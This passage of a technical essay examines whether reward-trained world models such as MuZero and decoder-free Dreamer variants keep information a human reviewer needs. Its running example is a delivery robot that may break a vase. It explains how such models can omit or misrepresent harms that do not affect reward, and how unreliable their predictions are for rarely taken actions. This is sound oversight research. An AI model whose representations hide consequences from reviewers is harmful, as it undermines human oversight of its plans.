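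Grimm and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, MuZero's loss bounds the value error only for the behaviour policy, but the proof of optimality requires the model to give correct values for all deterministic policies. They leave the effect of approximation errors to future work.

The guarantee also covers only average returns. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one state and two actions. One action always returns 0, and the other gives a return anywhere between −2 and 2, with an average of 0. A model in which both always return 0 is proper value equivalent, but an agent that wants to avoid large losses can't use it to tell the safe action from the gamble. Kastner et al. prove that proper value equivalence is enough only for objectives that depend on the average alone. They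 propose a model that matches the whole distribution of returns. This would help a reviewer who worries about rare large losses of reward, but the model could still leave out the vase, because the vase doesn't affect returns.

### Two transition tables for the vase

Proposition 3 of the 2021 paper is the general result behind the example. Suppose the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. Then a model can have any dynamics for $y$ and still be proper value equivalent.

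The proof builds such a model by keeping the rewards and the behaviour of $x$ unchanged and setting $y$ to an arbitrary fixed value $y_0$ after every move. The Bellman equation for $v_\pi$ depends on the next state only through $v_\pi(x')$, so changing the next $y$ doesn't change the equation, and the true value function is still its only solution. There is at least one such model for every possible $y_0$.

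In the room, $x$ is the progress of the delivery and $y$ is the condition of the vase. The table gives two complete models, both with deterministic transitions.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state if the vase breaks | Next state if the vase survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start, intact | straight | 0.942 | delivered, broken | delivered, intact |
| start, intact | detour | 0.914 | delivered, intact | delivered, intact |
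| start, broken | straight | 0.942 | delivered, broken | delivered, broken |
| start, broken | detour | 0.914 | delivered, broken | delivered, broken |
| delivered, intact | either | 0 | delivered, intact | delivered, intact |
| delivered, broken | either | 0 | delivered, broken | delivered, broken |

The models differ only in the top row. To compare their values, take any policy and let $q$ be the probability that it chooses the straight route from "start, intact". Both delivered states are worth 0 in both models, so in both

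$$v_\pi(\text{start, intact})=0.942\,q+0.914\,(1-q)+\gamma\times0$$

The value of "start, broken" has the same form, with the policy's probability for that state in place of $q$. The two models therefore agree on the value of every policy in all four states. Planning in either model leads to the straight route.

The model in the right-hand column makes a definite but false prediction about the vase, rather than just leaving it out. Even a flawless decoder attached to the model would show the reviewer an intact vase at the end of the straight route.

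Proposition 3 requires that the value of every policy in $\Pi$ not depend on the vase's state, and some policies in the example don't meet this condition. A policy that takes the straight route when the vase is intact and the detour when it is broken has a value of 0.942 in one start state and 0.914 in the other. The two tables still agree for this policy, but only because the vase breaks on the last move, after which no decision matters.

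Now suppose the vase breaks halfway, and consider a policy that stops the robot whenever it sees shards. In reality this policy never delivers the box by the straight route, but a model with an unbreakable vase predicts that it does, so the model is not equivalent with respect to all policies. The agent, however, does not need equivalence for all policies. If its latent state leaves out the vase, every policy it can compute from that state ignores the vase too, and the model with the unbreakable vase is again acceptable for those policies. Grimm and colleagues (2020) show more generally that, for an agent that can represent only certain policies and value functions, a model that is equivalent with respect to these is as good as any other.

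### What no decoder can bring back

The transition tables still have a place for the vase. A latent state may not, since an encoder can give the same vector to "delivered, intact" and "delivered, broken". The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, limits what anyone can recover afterwards. Let $Y$ be the condition of the vase, $Z$ the latent state and $D$ whatever a decoder or probe produces from $Z$ alone. Then

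$$I(Y;D)\le I(Y;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable gives about another. The decoder can rearrange the information in the latent state, but it can't add any about the vase.

Suppose the vase breaks in half of all trials, so its condition is one bit of information. If the latent state is the same vector whether or not the vase breaks, $I(Y;Z)=0$ and the best possible probe is right half the time. Suppose instead that one entry of the latent state matches the vase's condition in 90% of the trials where it breaks and 90% of those where it doesn't, and that the rest of the state adds no information about the vase. The latent state then carries about 0.53 bits about the vase's condition, and no probe can be right more than 90% of the time, however large its network or training set.

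The limit also applies to later states in a rollout. A deterministic dynamics network computes each latent state from the initial one and the actions, so if the encoder discards information about the vase, the state at unroll depth 10 can't contain that information either, except for what can be inferred from the actions.

That exception matters in practice. If the straight route always broke the vase in the training data, and the latent state records which route the robot took, a decoder can learn to draw shards after every straight route. The inequality allows this because the route is informative about the vase. But the picture then depends on a regularity that the decoder learned, and it will be wrong if somebody has moved the vase. Similarly, a decoder that receives the original photograph along with the latent state may draw a very good forecast of the room, but that forecast is the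 decoder's rather than the agent's.

A decoder with no information about the vase still has to fill in those pixels. If most training images show an intact vase, an intact vase is a good guess, so a sharp picture of one does not prove that the latent state contains what the picture shows. A decoder may also miss information that the latent state does contain, because the inequality sets only an upper limit on what a decoder can recover.

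### What theory says about self-prediction

Latent self-prediction seems better for the reviewer, because its loss has a target for the whole latent state. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) compare three kinds of encoder and work out what a perfect solution would have to contain.

| Kind of encoder | What its latent state must be enough to predict |
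| --- | --- |
| Value-sufficient | The best achievable return after each action |
| Self-predictive | The expected reward and the distribution of the next latent state |
| Observation-predictive | The expected reward and the distribution of the next observation |

They prove that an observation-predictive encoder is also self-predictive if it can update its latent state from each new observation, and that every self-predictive encoder is also value-sufficient. The reverse need not hold in either case. They classify EfficientZero, SPR and the TD-MPC family as self-predictive, but list MuZero, which has no loss on the next latent state, as "unknown".

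Suppose the encoder for the four-state room outputs only "start" or "delivered". From "start" and a choice of route, the model can predict both the reward and the next latent state exactly, so it meets both conditions for self-prediction with zero loss. But it can't predict the next observation, because the encoder merges the two start states, and the detour leads to an intact vase from one and a broken vase from the other. A perfectly self-predictive model may therefore leave out the vase, just as a value-equivalent model may.

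A collapsed encoder, which maps every input to the same latent state, also meets the condition on the next latent state, so Ni and colleagues pair that condition with another, such as reward prediction. If the agent also learns the optimal action values exactly, it can predict reward without a separate loss, because the expected reward is the value of an action minus the expected discounted value of the next state.

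When events are random, the usual squared-error loss also falls short of the ideal condition. Ni and colleagues show that this loss, with a stop-gradient on the target, leads at best to a correct average of the next latent state. If the vase breaks half the time, that average is midway between the vector for an intact vase and the vector for a broken one, and it may not correspond to any real room.

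### What training tends to keep

These results describe perfect solutions, and a given loss usually has many of them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, instead analyze the training process in a simplified setting with a linear encoder, a linear predictor and a fixed policy. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the latent states of all real states. If the predictor is always optimal for the current encoder, and a stop-gradient prevents gradients from flowing through the target, then $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stays constant throughout training. The columns of $\Phi$ can rotate together, but their lengths and the angles between them don't change. Columns that start out different therefore stay different, and the encoder doesn't collapse.

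Ni and colleagues extend this result to models with actions and incomplete observations, still for linear networks and without any reward-based loss. Their experiments with ordinary nonlinear networks on simulated robots are consistent with it. Without a stop-gradient, latent states with 50 entries came to vary in far fewer than 50 independent directions, and returns fell. But avoiding collapse only means that the latent state still carries some information, which could be about the vase or the pattern of the carpet.

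Tang and colleagues partly explain what information the encoder keeps. Under further assumptions, most importantly that the transition matrix is symmetric, training moves the encoder towards the matrix's eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a pattern of numbers, one per state, that an average step only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. Eigenvalues are near 1 for patterns that persist and near 0 for patterns that noise soon erases.

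Suppose that at each step the robot crosses to the other side of the room with probability 0.3, and a sturdy vase switches between standing and lying with probability 0.01. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.98, 0.4 and 0.392. *R2R2* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that there is always an eigenvalue of 1. That eigenvalue belongs to a pattern that is the same in every state and so carries no information. The eigenvalue 0.98 belongs to the vase and 0.4 to the robot's position. A two-entry encoder that reached the optimum would keep the vase and drop the robot's position, whatever the reward was.

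This is encouraging for oversight, since a vase usually stays as it is for a long time. But the theorem requires a symmetric matrix, in which every change is as likely as its reversal. It therefore doesn't cover irreversible damage, such as a shattered vase, which is the kind a reviewer most wants to catch. Tang and colleagues found that without symmetry, training can move away from the most informative patterns. Even with symmetry, they have no guarantee that training reaches the optimum, and in a two-state example it could get stuck elsewhere.

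Self-prediction also does not determine how the latent state encodes the information it keeps. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that if an encoder and predictor reach zero error, applying any invertible linear map to the latent states and adjusting the predictor to match keeps the error at zero. A suitable decoder could undo such a map, but the individual entries of the latent state have no fixed meaning, as in MuZero.

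### When the model has to keep the vase

These theorems establish that a trained network may omit the vase, not that it will. The acceptable set always includes the true model, along with many others that represent the vase correctly even though this isn't required. The network's input images include the vase, and if the network happens to encode it, a pure value loss creates no pressure to discard that information unless the capacity is needed for something else. Experiments are needed to determine which of the acceptable models training produces.

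The model also can't omit the vase if breaking it affects later reward. Suppose shards on the floor slow the next delivery, so the state "delivered, broken" is worth 0.05 less after discounting. The straight route is then worth 0.892 and the detour 0.914. The model with the unbreakable vase still assigns the straight route 0.942, so it is no longer value-equivalent, and an agent using it would choose the wrong route. An accurate value-equivalent model has to represent such consequences even if they are delayed and indirect.

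*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a model must keep the whole state. It studies linear systems with random noise, where the agent minimises a quadratic cost. The model learns its latent state by predicting the cost summed over several steps, much as MuZero predicts values. One assumption is that every part of the state eventually affects the cost. With enough data, the method then recovers the whole state, apart from a rescaling and a rotation or reflection of its axes.

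For example, suppose the cost depends only on a cart's position. The cart's velocity doesn't affect the current cost, but it changes the next position and therefore the next cost, so a model that ignored velocity would predict the wrong total cost. A vase beside the track never affects the cart, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption and the proof doesn't cover it.

Tian and colleagues also found that a MuZero-style model trained one step ahead may predict the next latent state along different axes from those of the encoder, because the cost can stay the same when the axes rotate. A decoder fitted to encoded states could then decode the predicted ones incorrectly, even though no information is missing. They suggest predicting latent states several steps ahead, or aligning the axes in a separate step.

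Many things in a real room affect reward in some way, which is a strong reason not to assume that the model leaves out most of the room. A vase heavy enough to stop the robot has to be in the model as an obstacle, so its position will probably be there even if its breakage isn't. An agent with many tasks has to keep more information than an agent with one, since each new reward brings new value functions for the model to get right. But discounting shrinks the effect of later rewards on value. At the original discount of 0.997 per step, a loss of 0.05 that arrives 1,000 steps later changes the present value by only 0.0025. Exact equivalence still requires the model to include that loss, but a network trained on noisy value targets may never learn it.

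### Why a reviewer needs the omitted part

If the reward measured everything people care about, a reviewer would not need a picture. The reviewer could decide from the values 0.942 and 0.914, and would only have to check that they were accurate. A picture is useful because it can show consequences that the reward leaves out. But by definition, a value-equivalent model may get those consequences wrong if they have no effect on later reward.

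In terms of functions, a reviewer who cares about the vase wants the expected next value of the function that is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is intact. Every value function in the room is 0 in both delivered states, so no weighted sum of them equals the reviewer's function. Two models can therefore give the same values but completely different answers for the vase. If the reviewer's function were such a sum, every model that passed the one-step tests for those value functions would also give the correct answer.

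The model still has to predict harms that reduce the agent's reward. A fall down the stairs, for example, would end the delivery, so the agent will avoid it without a reviewer's help. Human review is most useful for harms that don't reduce the agent's reward.

A model that predicts observations lets people put off deciding what matters. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the ideal case, in which the latent state holds the exact probability of every hidden state, given everything the agent has observed. If the dynamics are also known, this is enough to compute optimal values for any reward defined on the hidden states. Someone who later decides that vases matter can then use the model to rescore earlier plans, whereas a value-equivalent model may no longer contain the information needed to do so.

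Designers can close a particular gap by training the model to predict one more quantity. In the four-state room, adding the function for a broken vase to the tests for the value functions removes all 8 remaining degrees of freedom and leaves only the true transitions. This takes little extra capacity, and the model still doesn't need to generate images. But somebody has to think of the vase beforehand, and review was attractive because such things are hard to anticipate. Predicting the next image amounts to adding a function for every pixel, so nobody has to choose the functions, but it takes more capacity.

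## What is gained by dropping reconstruction

An agent that has to reconstruct every frame spends network capacity and training time on the images. Removing the reconstruction loss might therefore raise its scores, shorten its training, or both. The source of the gain matters for oversight. If the only gain is in computation, a reviewer can use some of the saved computation to recover a picture. But if the agent scores better because its latent state has dropped part of the scene, nobody can recover that part.

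### MuZero's results in 2019

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero on 57 Atari games and reported its scores as percentages of a human tester's. MuZero's median was 2,041%, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which learns action values without a world model. MuZero did better than R2D2 in 42 games. It also beat SimPLe, the best earlier agent with a world model, in every game they compared. SimPLe's model predicted the pixels of the next frame. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, even though AlphaZero searched with the real rules.

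So an agent can plan extremely well without predicting images. But we can't tell from these comparisons what effect dropping the decoder had. R2D2 and AlphaZero, like MuZero, had no decoder. SimPLe did predict images, but it also had no tree search and learned from about 400,000 frames per game, compared with MuZero's 20 billion.

The search clearly mattered. When Schrittwieser and colleagues removed it and trained the same kind of network to predict action values directly, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Neither version had a decoder, so the lack of one can't explain the difference.

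A fairer test changes only the agent's training signal. Researchers can add a reconstruction loss to MuZero or remove the one in Dreamer, as several groups did in 2026.

### Dreamer without its decoder

Deleting the reconstruction loss without replacing it works badly. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, tried this on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, and the agent scored 3.2%, against 14.5% for the ordinary DreamerV3. Reward prediction and the existing latent losses were evidently not enough to train a good encoder, so the new agents all use a substitute for reconstruction.

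Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, compare the latent state with features that the encoder has computed from the same image. A linear layer turns the latent state into a vector $k$ of the same length as the image features $e$. The substitute loss is

$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, over a batch of images, between entry $i$ of $k$ and entry $j$ of $e$. The first sum is small if every entry of $k$ rises and falls with its partner in $e$. The second, with the small weight $\alpha=0.0005$, discourages different entries from carrying the same information. If the encoder collapsed to a constant, all correlations would be 0 and every entry would cost 1.

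The rest of the R2-Dreamer agent is the same as DreamerV3. Morihira and colleagues trained R2-Dreamer on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies balance, swing or run, and on 50 Meta-World tasks for a simulated robot arm. They used five random seeds per task and presented the scores as learning curves. On average, R2-Dreamer scored about the same as DreamerV3 on both sets.

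It was faster, though. A million environment steps on one control task took 4.4 hours on a single graphics card, 37% less than the 7.0 hours DreamerV3 took in the same code. The original DreamerV3 code is better optimised and took 6.6 hours, so the saving against it is a third.

R2-Dreamer scored much higher than DreamerV3 on five control tasks with a shrunken object. In one, the agent has to swing a ball into a cup, and the ball is a twelfth of its normal size. An object of a few pixels hardly affects the reconstruction loss, so DreamerV3 probably failed to represent it well. In that case, the decoded picture would also have been a poor guide to the ball, and a reviewer would lose little by giving up the picture. Morihira and colleagues, who developed R2-Dreamer, designed these tasks to expose reconstruction's weakness with small objects.

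The choice of substitute for reconstruction also matters. Many decoder-free agents randomly shift their training images to prevent collapse. Adding these shifts to R2-Dreamer barely helped on the ordinary control tasks and made it significantly worse on those with tiny objects.

Hauri and Zenke's substitute for reconstruction, tested on Crafter, is closer to a JEPA model. Their agent, Dreamer-CDP, predicts the encoder's features for the next image from its running memory $h_t$, with the same kind of cosine loss as EfficientZero. After a million steps it scored 16.2%, against DreamerV3's 14.5%, but with seven runs the difference could be chance ($p=0.10$). Hauri and Zenke describe the two agents as on par.

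Whether Hauri and Zenke's decoder-free model outperforms DreamerV3 on Crafter depends on the measure. The Crafter score rewards variety, so reaching a new achievement in 1% of episodes adds more than raising an old one from 90% to 100%. DreamerV3 earned more total reward, 11.7 to 9.8. The DreamerV3 figures come from earlier publications rather than a side-by-side run. Still, the new model clearly improves on two earlier decoder-free versions of Dreamer, which scored 7.3% and 4.7%. Hauri and Zenke expect computational savings in complex environments but give no training times.

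*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduces NE-Dreamer, which has the most striking gain on scenes without added distractions. NE-Dreamer uses the same kind of correlation loss as R2-Dreamer, but applies it to predictions of the next image's features. A transformer (a network that processes sequences) makes these predictions from past latent states and actions. On four first-person navigation tasks, where the agent has to remember what it can no longer see, NE-Dreamer performed far better than DreamerV3 after 50 million steps. Both world models had 12 million parameters, and each had five runs. On the 20 control tasks, NE-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3. Bredis and colleagues report curves for both sets of tasks but no training times.

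I̶t would be a mistake to credit this gain to the missing decoder.

R2-Dreamer has no decoder either, and it did much worse on the navigation tasks. When Bredis and colleagues removed the transformer, or had it match the current image's features instead of the next image's, most of the gain disappeared. They did not try the transformer with a reconstruction loss, which might have worked just as well.

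*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), which compares DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer, notes that they also differ in their auxiliary networks and loss weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

On clean scenes, the decoder may help a little. *PH-Dreamer* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 averaged 735 on six control tasks after 500,000 steps, while a decoder-free version with a contrastive loss averaged 698. Well over half of the difference comes from one task, making a two-legged walker run.

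### When the background moves

Larger differences appear when something irrelevant moves behind the agent. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) replaced Dreamer's reconstruction loss with a contrastive one. Given the latent state and the next few actions, the model must pick out the features of the real future image from those of other images in the batch. Li trained the agent on three control tasks for a million steps, with three seeds each, and compared it with an older version of Dreamer.

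With a plain background, the contrastive agent and Dreamer ended with about the same performance. When coloured balls bounced around behind the body, the contrastive agent matched or beat Dreamer on two of the three tasks. When natural video played in the background, it did much better than Dreamer on all three, and Dreamer made little progress. Li also found that training steps were "substantially faster" without the decoder, but gives no figure.

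Li's third agent shows that removing the decoder is not enough to handle distracting backgrounds. It used latent self-prediction with a slowly updated target network, and scored about as well as the others on plain backgrounds. With moving balls in the background, it stayed near its starting score on every task. Li suspects that the encoder could satisfy the loss by representing the balls' motion instead of the body's. *CF-JEPA* (2026) makes a similar criticism of LeWorldModel, whose loss does not distinguish what the agent can control from what it can't.

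This seems to conflict with an earlier result, but the distractions were different. Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 entries of random noise to the state of simulated robots, and found that encoders trained to predict observations deteriorated much faster than self-predictive ones. A self-predictive encoder has an incentive to keep a bouncing ball, which is easy to predict, but it does better by dropping this noise, which was new at every step and so couldn't be predicted.

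Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the clearest numbers in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. Their agent, VIBES, is trained to learn a latent state that predicts the reward, and that predicts the next latent state as accurately as the full history could. A second network predicts the next latent state from the full history, and the loss penalises the gap between the two predictions. The latent state is also deliberately narrow, which encourages the agent to discard information that these predictions don't need.

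They tested it on control tasks with video backgrounds, changing body colours and a moving camera. They also trained their own architecture with a reconstruction loss, which gives a better comparison than DreamerV3 alone. The table gives average returns over five seeds after 500,000 steps.

| Task | VIBES | Same architecture with reconstruction | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 844 | 144 | 103 |
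| Swing up a pole on a cart | 696 | 543 | 339 |
| Run (cheetah) | 489 | 469 | 309 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 670 | 347 | 33 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 930 | 360 | 332 |
| Walk (two legs) | 574 | 639 | 547 |
| Mean | 701 | 417 | 277 |

The gain is large, averaging 284 points, but it varies widely between tasks. Reconstruction did about as well on the cheetah task and better on the walker task. Freed and colleagues say it is an open question when reconstruction stays competitive.

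There was no such gain on two robot-arm tasks with a photographed room in the background, which stayed still during each episode. DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851, and VIBES scored 562 and 757, but the differences were not statistically significant. However, VIBES had less than a third as many parameters, and a much smaller version of DreamerV3 scored only 435 and 105. A larger network apparently has enough capacity to model both the task and the background.

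To check what information the latent states had kept, Freed and colleagues also took each frame of the cube-lifting task and found the frames from other episodes with the most similar latent states. For DreamerV3, 41% of these showed the same room, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. VIBES had discarded most of the information about the room, as its designers intended.

This gain is also a problem for the reviewer. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES drops information that doesn't influence the reward, and that it has to learn a new representation when the reward changes. A vase that doesn't affect the reward is therefore a distractor, and the method drops it just as it would drop a video playing on the wall.

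*StarWM* (2026) gives a small example of the same trade-off. As backgrounds grew more complex, DreamerV3's latent states lost the object attributes that the task required, while a model that filters out irrelevant content kept them. But DreamerV3 precisely encoded the object's position, which the task did not depend on, and the filtering model hardly encoded it. DreamerV3 would therefore have been more useful to someone who wanted to know where the object would end up, even though its representation was worse for the task.

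*TaskSense* (2026) keeps reconstruction but filters the input for task relevance before it reaches the encoder. This could protect the score in a busy scene, but the filter may remove objects that don't matter to the task, such as the vase, before the model represents them.

### A robot policy that learned better with a decoder

In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues froze a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They then trained a small second policy to correct its actions, five at a time. The small policy practised in rollouts of a latent world model, which lasted up to 50 control steps, and needed no images during them.

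The world model learned by latent self-prediction, with the SIGReg penalty to prevent collapse, and by reconstructing the camera images from its predicted latent states. On LIBERO Long, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with several stages, the pretrained policy succeeded in 52.0% of episodes and the corrected one in 71.2%. When the world model was trained without the image loss, the same procedure improved the policy less. The paper shows this result in a chart without giving the figure.

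Tang and colleagues built on LeWorldModel, which had planned better without a decoder. They see no contradiction, suggesting that planning benefits from a compact latent state without unnecessary visual detail, while a policy may need richer information to learn which action suits each state and what each state is worth.

The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by using the same world model for both purposes. It also fits poorly with the results from R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer, which learn their policies in latent rollouts too but lost no performance on clean scenes without a decoder.

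The use of rewards in training may matter more. Dreamer-type agents train their encoders partly on rewards, but the robot's world model had no reward in its loss, and its success detector was trained later, on the finished latent states. Without the image loss, little in the training encouraged the model to represent small objects that matter for the task. Hauri and Zenke's results offer some support for this explanation. When they stopped the reward predictor from shaping Dreamer-CDP's latent state, its Crafter score fell from 16.2% to 12.7%.

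The robot system kept the image loss and still did not need much compute to train. Its world model trained for 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards, and its policy trained for 1.5 hours on one. A rival system that generates images during its rollouts and retrains the whole large policy needed 30 hours on four data-centre processors and reached 64.4%.

### Higher scores and cheaper training

How much computation images require depends mostly on how often the system has to produce them. DIAMOND, an Atari agent, generates each imagined frame by diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it over several passes. Its policy takes the frame as input. In *JEDI*, Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) moved the diffusion into a self-predictive latent state with a twelfth as many numbers. Over 26 games, their agent's average score was 1.450 times the human level, compared with 1.459 for DIAMOND,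 and training took 38 hours instead of 98 on the same type of processor. For each game, they reported the better result from two batch sizes.

This saves a lot of time with almost no loss in score. But Lim and colleagues also list DreamerV3, which has a decoder, at 12 hours on an older processor. DreamerV3 already avoids the most time-consuming part because it doesn't decode its imagined states. Dropping the reconstruction loss as well would save something closer to R2-Dreamer's 2.6 hours out of 7.

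A designer can keep most of that saving and still have pictures by using a detached decoder, which learns to reconstruct images from the latent states without passing gradients back to them. The decoder therefore doesn't change the latent states, the policy or the score. Hauri and Zenke, and Bredis and colleagues, trained such decoders to inspect what their agents had learned. Training one on every tenth batch in R2-Dreamer would add about a quarter of an hour to the 4.4 hours, if decoding time is proportional to the number of images. Once the agent is in use, the decoder has to run only on the rollouts that somebody wants to see.

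Whether this trade is worthwhile for the reviewer depends on why the designers dropped the reconstruction loss. If the scene is clean and the object of interest isn't tiny, dropping the loss hasn't reliably improved scores, so the designers can keep a joint decoder for up to about 60% more training time. Unlike a detached decoder's loss, a joint decoder's loss shapes the latent state, which puts some pressure on the model to represent the vase. If the world model learns without rewards and a policy then learns inside it, as in the robot experiment, the reconstruction loss may also raise the score.

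The hard case is a robot that works in front of a busy background, such as a warehouse aisle with people walking past. There, a joint decoder could lower the robot's score by hundreds of points on a thousand-point scale. A detached decoder would not lower the score, but it would have to reconstruct the aisle from the latent state, and the robot may score well because that state leaves the people out.

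## How far MuZero's own predictions can be trusted

A reviewer who has no picture of the robot's plan still has the predicted rewards and values. Even if these leave out the vase, the reviewer could use accurate predictions to work out how much reward the robot would lose if a veto made it take the detour. Experiments since 2020, mostly on small tasks, suggest that MuZero's predictions are accurate for the next few steps of the agent's usual behavior, but much less accurate for behavior it usually avoids.

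### Errors that grow with unroll depth

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They published the results in 2023 and revised them in 2024. All three tasks are deterministic, so each action sequence has one true outcome to compare with the model's prediction. For a sequence of $h$ actions starting at time $t$, they define the value prediction error as

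$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

where $r$ is the reward the environment really gives and $\hat r$ the reward the model predicts. The value network's estimate of what happens after the last step plays no part in it.

In the search worked by hand earlier, with $\gamma=0.9$, the detour "aside, forward, forward" delivered the box on the third move, so its true sum is 0.81. If the model predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 0.6 for these moves, its sum would be 0.486 and the error 0.324. For a whole policy, He and colleagues average the differences over the sequences the policy would choose and then take the absolute value, so predictions that are too high can cancel ones that are too low.

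This is a test of rewards only. A model that leaves out the vase can have an error of zero.

The behaviour policy should be the easiest case, since it collected the data the model learned from. The error was close to zero over short horizons, but it grew consistently as He and colleagues extended the horizon to the depth they had used to unroll the models in training, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. So these models weren't fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data. At 50 steps the errors were much larger.

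The robot with the box needs 20 steps for the straight route and 30 for the detour. A model trained on five-step rollouts, as MuZero was, would have to predict the delivery much further ahead than it was trained to. In most searches, the rollout would end before the reward, so the reviewer would see only a value estimate in place of the reward.

### Actions the agent seldom takes

He and colleagues then had the models evaluate every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. Cart Pole has two actions, so there were 256 sequences from each state. When they ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them, the less likely ones had larger errors in all three tasks. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the behaviour policy becomes more deterministic.

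A further test used only policies that the agent had at some stage of its training, since most of these sequences are senseless and a planner arguably has no need to predict them well. The model from one stage evaluated the behaviour policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the early models made large errors about the later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test covered only five steps there. So a model can be badly wrong about a good plan because the agent hasn't adopted it yet.

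This is awkward for a reviewer, who will most naturally ask what would happen if the robot did something else. Suppose the robot has nearly always gone straight, and the reviewer uses the model to predict the return of the detour. Predictions are least reliable for sequences like this one. The true values of the two routes differ by only 0.028, so an error of 0.03 on the detour could reverse their order or double the apparent loss in return from a veto. Letting the robot practise the detour first would probably help, although He and colleagues did not test this.

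One experiment tested what happens when the search itself explores unlikely actions. It replaced the policy prior with a uniform one, so that the prior no longer steered the search, and replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some degree, but much worse than the same search using the true environment instead of the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

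With the policy prior restored, search improved on the prior's choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than it would have with a perfect model. In Breakout, it never beat the prior. He et al. conclude that the prior both saves time and keeps the search among action sequences that the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that early in training the simulated trajectories had smaller errors when the prior guided the search.

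The value network has a similar weakness. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior and tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Scores collapsed with any amount of this search, even when it used the real environment's simulator instead of the learned dynamics. With the simulator, the value network was the only learned part the search relied on.

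In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the player has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and pick the action whose next state has the highest value. This did substantially worse than following the prior without any search. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that actions with a low prior are more likely to have large value errors. Their breadth-first search also passes the highest value up the tree instead of the average, so a single value that is much too high can decide the move.

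### Why the agent plays well anyway

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) investigated how MuZero can play well if its predictions are this poor. They trained one model each for 9x9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a decoder to every model and a self-prediction loss to the Atari models, so the study only partly replicates the earlier work, but its results agree. Errors generally grew with unroll depth, more in the Atari games than in the board games. They were also larger in positions from the agent's early games, which no longer resemble the ones it plays.

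Their explanation is that the search uses averages. Write the value predicted in one simulation as $\mu+\delta_i$, where $\mu$ is the correct value and $\delta_i$ the error. The average over $n$ simulations is then

$$\mu+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_i$$

Averaging predictions can cancel their errors, as when errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 average to zero. In Go, averaging the values along 15 or 30 imagined steps significantly reduced the error. In Pong it made no difference, because the values were consistently too high or consistently too low. The values still stayed within a limited range, and the agent's play did not suffer.

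Averaging over more simulations does not always improve play. When Guei and colleagues gave the agents more simulations per move, play improved in Go and Gomoku and stayed the same in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman it got worse after several thousand simulations, possibly because accumulated errors outweighed the benefit. Hamrick and colleagues also found that 625 simulations gave slightly lower scores than the usual 10 to 50, by a median of 4.7 percentage points across seven tasks.

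The average return of an action at the root of the search tree is therefore better evidence for a reviewer than any single line of the log. But actions the agent doesn't favour get few simulations, so averaging does little to improve their already less reliable predictions. Guei and colleagues also measured value errors by comparing the network's prediction from an imagined state with its prediction from the real observation, not with the return the agent went on to get. Their measure doesn't detect errors that both predictions share.

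### Two paths through latent space

A reviewer might try to check a rollout by comparing the imagined latent state with the one the robot later encodes from real observations. The robot imagines ten steps, carries them out, and encodes its new camera image. Software then measures the distance between the two states. A large distance would be a sign that the model had gone wrong.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, found that this comparison can fail even when the agent is doing well. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car's state consists of its position and velocity, and the latent state had just four numbers. MuZero rescales each latent state so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1, which leaves only two entries free to vary.

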